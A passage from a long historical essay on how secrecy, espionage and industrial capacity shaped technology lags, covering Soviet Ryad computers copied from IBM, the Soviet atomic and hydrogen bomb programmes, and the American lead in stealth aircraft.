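Most Ryad-2 models came after 1977. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared individual models and put the gap at seven to eight years for both Ryad generations. It added about four years for ordinary users to account for quantity, quality and value for money. The agency's 1977 report had put the Soviet Union roughly ten years behind, a broader judgement that covered the level of technology as well as first deliveries.

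In the bookkeeping model, L (the time before a useful leak) was at most a year or two for System/360, and absorption took the other five or six years. A spy who delivered every IBM manual on the day of the announcement could have saved the bloc very little time.

IBM was already delivering System/370 before the first Ryad reached a customer. A follower that waits until each product has succeeded and then takes several years to reproduce it will stay several years behind, however good its access. The CIA predicted a similar outcome in 1973, saying that Soviet industrial practice would freeze the Ryad design while American technology advanced.

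In 1980 the agency was more pessimistic, predicting that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. This forecast concerns machines in use, many of them several years old, whereas the seven-year lag refers to new products, so it does not mean that the lag would double to about fifteen years. The analysts did expect the gap between new products to widen, too. In 1985 their successors thought that the overall American lead would grow only slightly during the rest of the decade.

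The shortfall in production was worse than the delays. A senior Soviet planner had hinted in 1971 that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryads would be available by 1975, but the bloc built only about 1,700. Soviet plants could not make enough good chips, and the military had first pick of those. Western factories had automated much of the wiring and assembly that Soviet workers still did by hand. The computers delivered had only about a quarter of the planned memory, and their disc drives were poor and scarce. This limited the value of IBM's programs, many of which needed more memory and disc space than a Ryad had.

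Customers then got little help with installation or repairs. Soviet planners judged a computer factory chiefly by how many central processors it produced, so its managers had no reason to spend money on either. Replacing a faulty part could take a year, compared with hours or days in the United States. At one agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, an ES-1020 stood for three years in a room without air conditioning and kept overheating. The institute's machinery ran for three hours a day against a target of fifteen. Goodman wrote that by the late 1970s the Soviet Union was producing more computers than it could properly support.

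### Export controls and the KGB

Western governments could do little to withhold IBM's manuals, but they had more control over the machinery for making chips, discs and memories. CoCom hindered Soviet purchases of chip-making equipment, as the CIA reported in 1973. Washington also refused a licence for two plants, worth nearly $50 million, to make magnetic tape and disc packs. Still, Soviet laboratories and factories bought a good deal of American, British, Japanese and French chip-making equipment, some of it legally and some in breach of CoCom rules. One illegal purchase, of presses and test equipment for magnetic memory cores, allowed Soviet factories to fit larger memories in the models they developed after 1974.

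The West learned much more about Soviet collection in 1981 and 1982 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. He handed over several thousand documents from the KGB's scientific and technical branch, which showed what Soviet industries had asked for and how much of it the collectors had obtained. The CIA relied on documents of this kind in 1985 when it estimated how much time stolen technology had saved Soviet weapons projects. That time was valuable to weapons designers, but Ryad shows how much work could remain after the collectors had succeeded.

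Even a turnkey factory, which the Defense Science Board ranked as the top channel for transferring technology, depended on local suppliers. The Soviet Union openly bought a complete plant in Yerevan from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, a durable type that suited military computers. The firm handed over the plant in December 1976 with extensive documentation, and stopped making plated-wire memory itself that year. The plant could in theory make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under a twentieth of its capacity for that period. The CIA's 1985 report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese equipment.

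### What kept the gap open

Soviet computing had fallen well behind before anyone copied System/360. The M-220, a transistor computer important to the Soviet military, appeared in late 1964, about six years after the first large American commercial transistor computer. Some Soviet critics blamed the decision to copy for the lag, and the country did lose some of its own design lines as a result. Rameev left, the Ural family had no successor in the programme, and production of the Minsk-32 ended in 1975.

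Copying kept the Soviet bloc a follower, but it doesn't explain why the bloc followed so slowly. Ryad accounted for less than a fifth of Soviet computer output by value in 1975. Lebedev's old institute went on to develop the Elbrus, which owed more to the American firm Burroughs than to IBM, yet in 1984 the Soviet Union still had no supercomputer, eight years after the first American one went on sale. Japanese firms also adopted IBM's architecture, and Goodman judged them the most successful at it.

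Export controls explain part of the delay, especially for the largest Ryads, which needed fast chips that Soviet plants were still making only experimentally in 1973. They can't explain the year-long repairs or the idle computers, and the Yerevan plant shows that lifting a restriction did not guarantee results. East Germany built a better machine under the same controls and with its own planned economy, but the comparison is imperfect because its West German contacts made the controls easier to evade.

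The planning system explains more of the evidence. It rewarded factories for output rather than working computers, gave managers little reason to risk a new product, and separated the institutes that designed machines from the plants that made them. It is impossible to say how many of the seven years each cause contributed, because the bloc's planned economy was always under export controls.

American secrecy did very little to preserve the United States' lead in general-purpose computers, which lasted even though anyone could buy IBM's manuals. The physicist Edward Teller contrasted this open field with the secret field of nuclear weapons. Soviet secrecy probably did more to maintain the gap. The Soviet government restricted its specialists' travel, which cut them off from the foreign engineers who could have taught them most. In 1985 the CIA listed the "extraordinary compartmentalization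 of information" among the causes of the Soviet lag, because teams duplicated work they didn't know others were doing.

Ryad's Soviet designs also came under military control in January 1969, when the programme's leaders gave Ministry of Defence inspectors the final say. V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, the chief designer from 1977, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's history that this made the computers heavier, more expensive and slower to develop, and made it harder to work with foreign partners. The ministry bought no more than a fifth of the computers. Levin defends the decision and says that military standards improved reliability, but he concedes that the finished machines still needed to be much more reliable.

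## Spies and independent rediscovery: nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were the secret field in Teller's comparison with computers, yet the American monopoly on them lasted only about four years. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy of it on 29 August 1949. Soviet spies had delivered a description of the bomb before the American test, which probably saved the Soviet Union two or three years. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build an industry, which spies could not supply, and this took much of the four years between the tests.

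### What the spies delivered

Soviet physicists were studying nuclear chain reactions before there were any bomb secrets to steal. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked on the subject from 1939, using a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published openly. Peierls and Otto Frisch also drew on that paper in the 1940 memorandum that alerted the British government to the possibility of a bomb. The German invasion of June 1941 halted most of the Soviet work.

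That October John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed on a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Soviet leaders did nothing with it. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence and the police, thought the material from his British spies was suspiciously good. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, first saw the intelligence that autumn. He reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

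The most detailed material came from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team there, gave a courier in Santa Fe a description and detailed diagram of the bomb, as MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Ted Hall, a teenage American physicist, separately supplied the design. Historians identified a fourth spy in the project, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, who worked from notes on KGB files, put the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material.

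Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists that the intelligence from spies existed. He proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in seminars, and his colleagues then did the work independently, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

### What the Americans published

Within days of Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Americans hoped to inform public debate and forestall wilder speculation, but the more cautious British government was alarmed. The report described in general terms how the Americans had produced both bomb materials, plutonium and enriched uranium, but did not discuss the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

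General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought that a single approved account would show former employees what they could and couldn't talk about. He considered the advanced technical secrets the important ones. The historian Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that Groves's critics, who worried more about the general outline, were closer to the truth. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they had to train. They could hand it to anyone, whereas only Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues saw what Fuchs had sent.

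### Uranium and factories

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Groves had tried to keep the world's supplies in Western hands, and that December he claimed control of about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops had also removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany assigned to Soviet occupation. They missed another hundred tons hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton helped to find it and shipped it home, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Uranium had seemed scarce largely because few people had looked for it, and in 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in their own zone of Germany.

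The Soviet project employed perhaps a thousand people in early 1945. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000, Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. About half were mining or prospecting for uranium, and some 200,000 were in construction.

Turning the diagram into a bomb was also slow. Khariton's team was already working on its own design but decided that copying the American one was safer. He had to justify his request for 70 people for the new weapons laboratory, and he ended up needing many times that number. The physicists knew little about manufacturing, so in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer took charge of it. Khariton later maintained that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

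### How much time the spies saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage. This is a historian's judgement rather than a calculation, but one American forecast gives it some independent support. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes an assessment that weighed a country's scientific talent, industry and access to uranium, and predicted a Soviet bomb five years from 1946, or about 1951. The forecasters did not know about Fuchs, who confessed only in 1950, so they were in effect estimating how long the Soviet Union would need without his help. Other forecasts were much later. Arthur Compton, who had directed one of the main wartime laboratories, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need until at least 1952 and that he wouldn't be surprised if they took until 1970.

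Gordin doubts that the spies saved Soviet scientists any time, because the scientists checked everything so laboriously, but he grants that the spying greatly reduced their uncertainty. Checking a design is normally quicker than inventing one, so the spies probably saved them some time. Khariton's account suggests that the saving was smaller than the amount of stolen information would imply, but he had reason to stress his own team's contribution.

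Britain had more inside knowledge of the American bomb than the Soviet Union did. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after Congress ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, they wrote a manual of the bomb from memory. Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful because he remembered so much detail, partly because he had been spying for the Soviet Union. Britain still needed five years, from 1947 to 1952, to produce its bomb, because other branches of government were slow to release skilled staff and the team changed the design twice. The Soviet Union worked mainly from documents, but it gave the bomb absolute priority and finished three years before Britain.

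In the bookkeeping model, the design leaked immediately (L was zero). The Soviet Union took four years to absorb it and would have needed about six or seven working independently. Secrecy about the design therefore gained the United States no time against the Soviet Union, though perfect secrecy would have gained it two or three years.

Those years may have mattered as much as the two that Britain lost through the Nene sale. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, and some historians think having the bomb helped change his mind.

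### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion through nuclear fusion. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller proposed the American design in early 1951. Fuchs had confessed to spying the year before, so he can't have passed that design to the Soviet Union.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between them | Years behind the first US hydrogen bomb test |
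|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 4 | 1 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 | 15 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 | 16 |

The American lead in hydrogen bombs was about one year or three, depending on whether the Soviet device of August 1953 counts as a hydrogen bomb. That device, which Andrei Sakharov nicknamed the "layer cake", had about 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, as Wellerstein and Geist report in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017). An American panel that examined its fallout argued that it was not a "true" hydrogen bomb, because fusion had supplied no more than a fifth of its power. The Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb in the megaton range in November 1955, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

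The layer cake is decent evidence that the Soviet designers were working independently in 1953, since a team that had the American design would have had little reason to build a different one. But it doesn't rule out a leak before 1955. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed in *The Nuclear Express* that a spy at Los Alamos had passed on the secret. Historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Khariton and two colleagues had already taken the dispute as the starting point for their own history, *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996).

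The case that China developed its bombs independently is stronger. MacKenzie writes that apparently nobody in its programme had worked on Soviet or Western bomb design. Moscow promised China a prototype atomic bomb in 1957 and then broke the promise. The Chinese remembered the two Soviet weapon designers sent to advise them as "mute monks", though the designers left behind some shredded but legible papers in 1960. China nevertheless went from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than any other country. Britain and the Soviet Union also took less time than the United States had. France took longer, and historians know less about its programme.

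In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned an article of conjectures about how the Teller-Ulam design worked, and the government sued to stop it. The government eventually failed, and by suing it had confirmed that some of the guesses were right.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from published literature alone. The project, called the Nth Country Experiment, was meant to show how far the next country seeking nuclear weapons could get without access to secret information. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966, according to the National Security Archive (2025).

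The designers could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away. Livermore had expected the job to take one year, but it took three years of part-time work, ending in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. An official summary called the design workable. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

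The record doesn't support the claim, often made by journalists, that the experiment proved anybody can design a bomb. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) notes that censors removed nearly everything that would show whether the design was sound. In the passages that survive, Livermore's reviewers disagreed with some of the numbers and thought the designers were too confident about the size of the explosion. The only evidence on the other side is one remark, remembered decades later. Wellerstein's hunch is that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, well short of Hiroshima.

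The three were also unusually able. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They also didn't build anything, and an appendix to their report estimated that a plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff.

### Centrifuges without foreign help

After 1945, the material for a bomb remained harder to obtain than the design. The gas centrifuge made it easier to obtain by spinning uranium gas at high speed to separate out the form of uranium that bombs need. Groves had abandoned the centrifuge during the war because early models kept breaking down, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. Scientists in five countries resumed work on centrifuges in the following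 decades.

R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, studied the history of centrifuges in 20 countries. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concluded that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s type without foreign help or export-controlled goods. Thirteen of the 20 had managed without outside help, according to LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) also cites Kemp's work, but its figure of 14 counts countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

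Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme remained hard, and Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed at it. Export controls on machinery could still make such problems worse, but he wanted governments to focus mainly on states' reasons for seeking a bomb. Most of the countries that could have built one stopped short of doing so.

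"Without foreign help" here means only that these states had no foreign supplier or adviser. They could still read what others had published, and they knew that centrifuges worked. Some states did steal the technology. Pakistan reportedly acquired its methods through A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a European enrichment company, but Kemp's count suggests that it could have developed centrifuges by itself.

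### The case for tacit knowledge

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons are harder to build than the published designs suggest, because much of the necessary skill is tacit and passes between people who work together. If every state stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, they wrote, this skill might vanish, and later builders would then have to reinvent the bomb even if diagrams survived.

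Mackenzie and Spinardi's first evidence was Los Alamos. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Teller not to go there because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer models needed the judgement of people who had worked on real tests. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that training such a person took about ten years, and that the United States had only about 50 of them at the height of the Cold War.

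As far as anyone can tell, every later national programme to build the bomb took longer than the Manhattan Project. American officials believed that China had given Pakistan a proven design, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought advanced equipment from half a dozen Western countries and Japan but was short of skilled people, and it had no bomb when the Gulf War ended its programme in 1991.

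MacKenzie and Spinardi raised most of the objections to their argument themselves. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to call testing indispensable, although colleagues who favoured a ban agreed with them about the role of judgement. Nearly all the designers had worked only on sophisticated weapons, and a crude one may need less skill. The length of the national programmes is also weak evidence of how long design takes, because each programme had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium at the same time.

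The first test in every country after the United States seems to have worked, which is the most awkward fact for the argument that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. Livermore had access to Los Alamos's documents, yet its first two tests failed in 1953, one so feebly that the test tower was left standing. Dennis treats this as a striking example of missing tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and was trying a new type of bomb, while the Soviet and British teams had started from a design they knew had worked. Livermore's failures may therefore owe more to the risks of a new design.

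Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. That fits Kemp's findings, since a competent team can develop its own tacit knowledge over time. Much of the delay would occur even if the leader kept no secrets.

### Knowing that it works

Every builder after 1945 knew that an atomic bomb would work, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known. The Nth Country designers listed this among their advantages over the wartime scientists.

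Proof that the bomb worked made the most difference to governments. In May 1945, after more than three years of stolen reports, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Hiroshima also frightened Stalin, so proof that the bomb worked doesn't fully explain his change of mind. Britain's test in 1952 undermined the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and China's in 1964 had a similar effect in the developing world.

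Followers could also put their work in a better order. The Americans had pursued plutonium and enriched uranium at the same time because they could not be sure that either would work. Once the Soviets knew that both had worked, they could safely put plutonium first. This saved them time, but not the cost of a second industry, because they still built uranium enrichment plants.

Knowing that the bomb worked was probably worth more to the Soviet Union than everything its spies sent. The country had the physicists and could mobilise the labour, but its government had not committed itself to the project, which might have stayed at laboratory scale for years without Hiroshima. Holloway's date of 1951 or 1952 for a Soviet bomb without espionage assumes that Hiroshima still happened, so the two or three years saved by espionage are in addition to a larger gain that nobody has measured. Decades of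 knowing that the bomb worked did little for Iraq, whose programme was short of skilled people. The United States could have withheld this knowledge only by not using the bomb and keeping its tests undetected.

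## Hiding a design when the physics is public: stealth aircraft

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, but the American lead in stealth aircraft lasted about 35, from 1983, when the first one entered service, to 2018, when China's first did. Designers shape and coat a stealth aircraft so that radar can detect it only at close range. The physics they rely on was never secret, and a Soviet scientist published an important part of it in 1962. The United States hid the designs, the materials and, for several years, the aircraft themselves.

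### How shape and coating defeat radar

A radar transmits radio waves and picks up whatever bounces back. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on the way back. Each journey weakens the signal in proportion to the square of the distance, so the echo fades with the fourth power of the distance. Its strength is also proportional to the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how large an object looks to radar. For any given radar, then,

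detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

Detection distance falls only with the fourth root of an aircraft's radar cross-section, which makes the designer's job very hard. In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, set out to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an American aircraft by a factor of ten. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, by the historian Westwick (2021), points out that this meant cutting the cross-section by a factor of 10,000 (10 × 10 × 10 × 10). The table shows what smaller cuts achieve for an aircraft that a radar can initially detect at 200 kilometres.

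| Cut in radar cross-section | Detection range |
|---|---|
| None | 200 km |
| 10 times | 112 km |
| 100 times | 63 km |
| 10,000 times | 20 km |

A jet at 900 kilometres per hour takes more than 13 minutes to fly 200 kilometres but only 80 seconds to fly 20. The defender would also need about ten times as many radars to watch a border and a hundred times as many to cover a whole country.

Most of the reduction in radar reflection comes from the aircraft's shape. A flat metal panel reflects radar much as a mirror reflects light, so designers can tilt it to send most of the wave away from the radar. They also line up the edges of the wings and tail so that their reflections go in only a few directions, and they bury the engines inside the body. They coat the cockpit glass to stop waves from entering and bouncing around inside. Absorbing materials turn some of the remaining energy into heat.

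The Russian state firm Rostec argues in *Visible-Invisible* (2022) that coating an aircraft is much cheaper than reshaping it. But coatings achieve much less by themselves. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) predicted that the Soviet Union could use absorbing materials to cut the radar cross-section of its existing aircraft about tenfold, and only from the front. Detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, so a radar could still detect such an aircraft at more than half the original distance.

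### Ufimtsev's book

To design the shape, engineers had to predict its radar echo from a drawing. The usual method, physical optics, calculates the electric currents that a radar wave sets up across a smooth surface and the waves those currents send out, but it omits the extra currents that gather along edges and corners. According to IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction*, these extra currents often produce most of the echo in directions away from the mirror-like reflection. The omission hardly mattered for ordinary aircraft, because their mirror-like reflections were much stronger than the rest of the echo. Once a designer had angled the surfaces to send those reflections away from the radar, most of the remaining echo came from the edges.

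Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, worked out how to add the missing part. A Moscow publisher brought out his book on the subject in 1962, and a US Air Force division that studied foreign technology translated it into English in 1971. Denys Overholser, a mathematician at Skunk Works, Lockheed's department for secret aircraft, saw that it could be used to design stealth aircraft. His boss, Ben Rich, later called it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology" (Richelson 2013).

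Lockheed used a computer program called Echo 1 to predict the radar echo of a proposed design. Echo 1 could calculate in only two dimensions, according to DARPA's *Stealth*, so Lockheed's engineers built their aircraft out of flat panels. Lockheed's rival Northrop also used Ufimtsev's theory but gave more influence to its aerodynamics experts, who preferred curves.

Ufimtsev solved a general problem about how waves scatter, but he did not design an aircraft. Yet when Rich published his memoirs in the 1990s, the Moscow Times article *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* announced that Russian science had invented stealth, and it dated Ufimtsev's book to 1966. American firms were working on aircraft with small radar cross-sections before he published. Convair, for instance, began designing a triangular spy plane called Kingfish in 1957, according to Sandboxx's *The birth of stealth*.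 The US Air Force had also paid for research on radar scattering since the 1950s, notably at universities in Michigan and Ohio, and Ufimtsev kept up with the unclassified American papers. His theory gave American engineers a much better way to calculate scattering at a time when they had the computers to use it.

The Soviet Union had the theory nine years before the American translation but made no comparable use of it. Ufimtsev, who later taught in California, said that senior Soviet designers were "absolutely uninterested" in his theories. Rostec gives a more flattering explanation, saying that Soviet institutes investigated stealth and concluded that such aircraft would be expensive, perform worse in other ways and suit few missions. Rostec supplies parts for Russia's own stealth fighter, so it has a reason to present a missed opportunity as a deliberate decision.

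Still, the explanation is plausible. The F-117, the first American stealth aircraft in service, was slower than sound, carried two bombs and could not defend itself against a fighter. Stealth was also more useful to the United States than to the Soviet Union, because American aircraft would have to get through heavier air defences. US Defense Secretary Harold Brown estimated in 1980 that Moscow had spent probably more than $100 billion on air defence, far more than Washington had. Soviet designers would also have needed good computers to calculate radar echoes and to keep an unstable aircraft in the air, and Soviet computing was years behind.

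### From Confidential to a press conference

DARPA asked five companies what it would take to make an aircraft practically undetectable, and in January 1975 it picked McDonnell Douglas and Northrop to continue. It had not invited Lockheed, because DARPA's staff did not know about the radar-evading features of the spy plane Lockheed had built for the CIA. The CIA then let Lockheed describe that work, and the company joined the competition on a one-dollar contract. Lockheed won the order for two small prototypes, called Have Blue, and the first flew in December 1977.

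The programme started at Confidential, the lowest level of classification. The Pentagon made it a special access programme in 1976, according to Westwick. William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, dated the decision to hide its existence to 1977, when officials also increased spending on the technology tenfold. By either date it was too late to hide the idea, because Soviet officials had learned of the project by 1975, within a year of the first studies, from American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*.

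More leaks followed in August 1980. The *Armed Forces Journal* reported that several types of stealth aircraft had already flown and that the programme was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, although only a few dozen officials knew the details. On 22 August Brown called a press conference and confirmed that the technology existed. According to the transcript in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), he said that denying the programme was no longer credible and that he wanted to redefine what remained secret. Perry then listed what would stay secret: the techniques, how well each one worked, the aircraft under development, and their budgets and dates.

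Reporters questioned how secret it had been, since newspapers had written about an "invisible bomber" in March 1979. Brown replied, "Then why are you all here?" When one reporter asked about a report that three test aircraft had crashed because of their odd shape, Perry said it was incorrect. Both Have Blue prototypes had crashed by then, though not because of their shape.

The announcement came ten weeks before a presidential election in which Ronald Reagan was accusing President Jimmy Carter of neglecting defence. Reagan's allies said the administration had leaked the secret on purpose and the Soviets now had as much as ten years' warning to prepare countermeasures, according to The Press' *F.B.I. probe of leak* (1980). Carter denied that he or anyone at the White House acting on his instructions had leaked it. A House subcommittee later called Brown's announcement "a serious mistake" that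 had seriously damaged national security, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure*.

There is little evidence in the record that Brown's disclosure did damage. Soviet officials had known about the research for five years, and Brown revealed nothing about how to make an aircraft stealthy. In 1984 the CIA thought the Soviets had probably increased their own research in the early 1980s because of the obvious American interest. That timing is consistent with the critics' complaint, but the leaks and the growth of the programme could explain the increase equally well. The disclosure also had some value for Washington, because a weapon can deter adversaries only if they know about it.

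### What stayed hidden after 1980

| Period | What the Pentagon acknowledged | What it still hid |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–80 | General efforts to reduce radar cross-section | The stealth programme's existence |
| 1980–88 | The technology works and test aircraft have flown | Shapes, materials, budgets, dates and the F-117 itself |
| 1988–91 | The F-117 and B-2 exist, and roughly what they look like | Materials, measured cross-sections and tactics |
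| After 1991 | How the F-117 performed in a large war | Materials, measured cross-sections and most tactics |

The F-117, the production version of Have Blue, first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not admit that it existed until November 1988. Officials classified the cost figures partly so that nobody could work out the dates from the flow of money, according to the 1980s magazine article *What You Don't See Is What You Get*. In 1986 the Air Force nearly sent F-117s to bomb Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal them. They flew their first combat mission in Panama in 1989, after the unveiling.

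The aircraft's shape was the best-kept part of the secret. In August 1985 American intelligence agencies produced a Top Secret estimate of how the Soviet Union might react to stealth. It included a drawing of a stealth aircraft taken from *Aviation Week*, and Richelson notes that the magazine's guess was badly wrong. If cleared American analysts had to rely on a magazine, Soviet analysts probably had nothing much better.

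Soviet officers read the same magazines. In March 1983 a Soviet air-defence journal printed Major V. Ionov's *On the Program to Design 'Invisible' Aircraft*, which drew openly on the foreign press. According to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*, a 1988 CIA memo found that one British-born journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 per cent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth. The CIA did not entirely mind this. Published estimates of the radar cross-section of the B-2, Northrop's stealth bomber, ranged from 5 square metres down to a millionth of a square metre. By the fourth-root rule, a Soviet planner who took both extremes seriously would have been unsure of the bomber's detection range by a factor of about 47.

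American analysts also had trouble judging Soviet progress. In February 1986 an industry newsletter reported that satellites had found what some analysts thought was a prototype Soviet stealth fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted*. The CIA's 1988 memo also said the Soviets might have reached the prototype stage. Russia did not fly a stealth fighter until 2010.

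### A wreck, an engineer, a drone and stolen files

The US lost no F-117s in the 1991 Gulf War. On the first night of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in March 1999, F-117s flew ten sorties and all returned safely. Three nights later, a Serbian crew shot one down with a missile of a 1960s Soviet design.

The crew did not need stolen designs to do this. By most accounts they used an old long-wavelength search radar, against which stealth shaping works less well, and switched on their targeting radar for only seconds at a time. American aircraft had also been using similar routes on successive nights. The Americans had therefore failed to keep their tactics secret, because the Serbs learned about them by watching.

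The wreckage then gave others a chance to study the aircraft. In 2011 a former Croatian military chief said that Chinese agents had bought pieces from local farmers, but Chinese officials denied this. Anyone who obtained a piece could analyse the coating and see how Lockheed had joined the panels. But the shape had been public for a decade, and American designers had since abandoned the flat panels, which were a product of 1970s computing. A sample of the coating also would not fully show how to make it, as with the Nene's turbine blades.

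Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2's propulsion system at Northrop, helped China between 2003 and 2005 to design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect by its heat. Prosecutors said that he had received at least $110,000. A court in Hawaii convicted him in 2010 and sentenced him to 32 years in prison the following year. Unlike a wreck, an experienced designer could answer China's questions and adapt his knowledge to a new weapon. The Defense Science Board had ranked this kind of active teaching far above the sale of products. However, Gowadia specialised in exhausts and could not have supplied the rest of a stealth aircraft.

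In December 2011 Iran obtained an almost undamaged RQ-170, an American stealth drone. Iran said it had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran displayed what it called a copy in 2014, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officers said was modelled on the RQ-170. This shows that Iran could reproduce the outline and make it fly, but not that the copy is stealthy, because stealth depends on coatings, joints and internal structure that nobody can judge from a photograph.

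The largest thefts were probably of computer files. American newspapers reported in 2009 that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35, the newest American stealth fighter. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in California to helping hackers in China steal data on military aircraft, including the F-35 and the older F-22, between 2008 and 2014. The files probably helped Chinese engineers refine later designs. But most of the design of China's first stealth fighter can't have come from them, because the aircraft flew in January 2011 and engineers must have settled its basic layout some years earlier.

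### The Russian and Chinese aircraft

Russia first flew its stealth fighter, the Su-57, in 2010. China's J-20 flew a year later and entered service in 2018, according to DARPA. The Russian air force received its first production Su-57 at the end of 2020.

| Aircraft | Country | First flight | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | United States | 1981 | 1983 |
| F-22 | United States | 1997 | 2005 |
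| Su-57 | Russia | 2010 | 2020 |
| J-20 | China | 2011 | 2018 |

The length of the American lead depends on which aircraft one compares. The J-20 came 35 years after the F-117, the first stealth aircraft of any kind, but 13 years after the F-22, its American equivalent, which is also a fast fighter with its own radar and air-to-air missiles. The lead in stealth bombers is still growing, because the B-2 became operational in 1997 and neither country is known to have anything like it in service.

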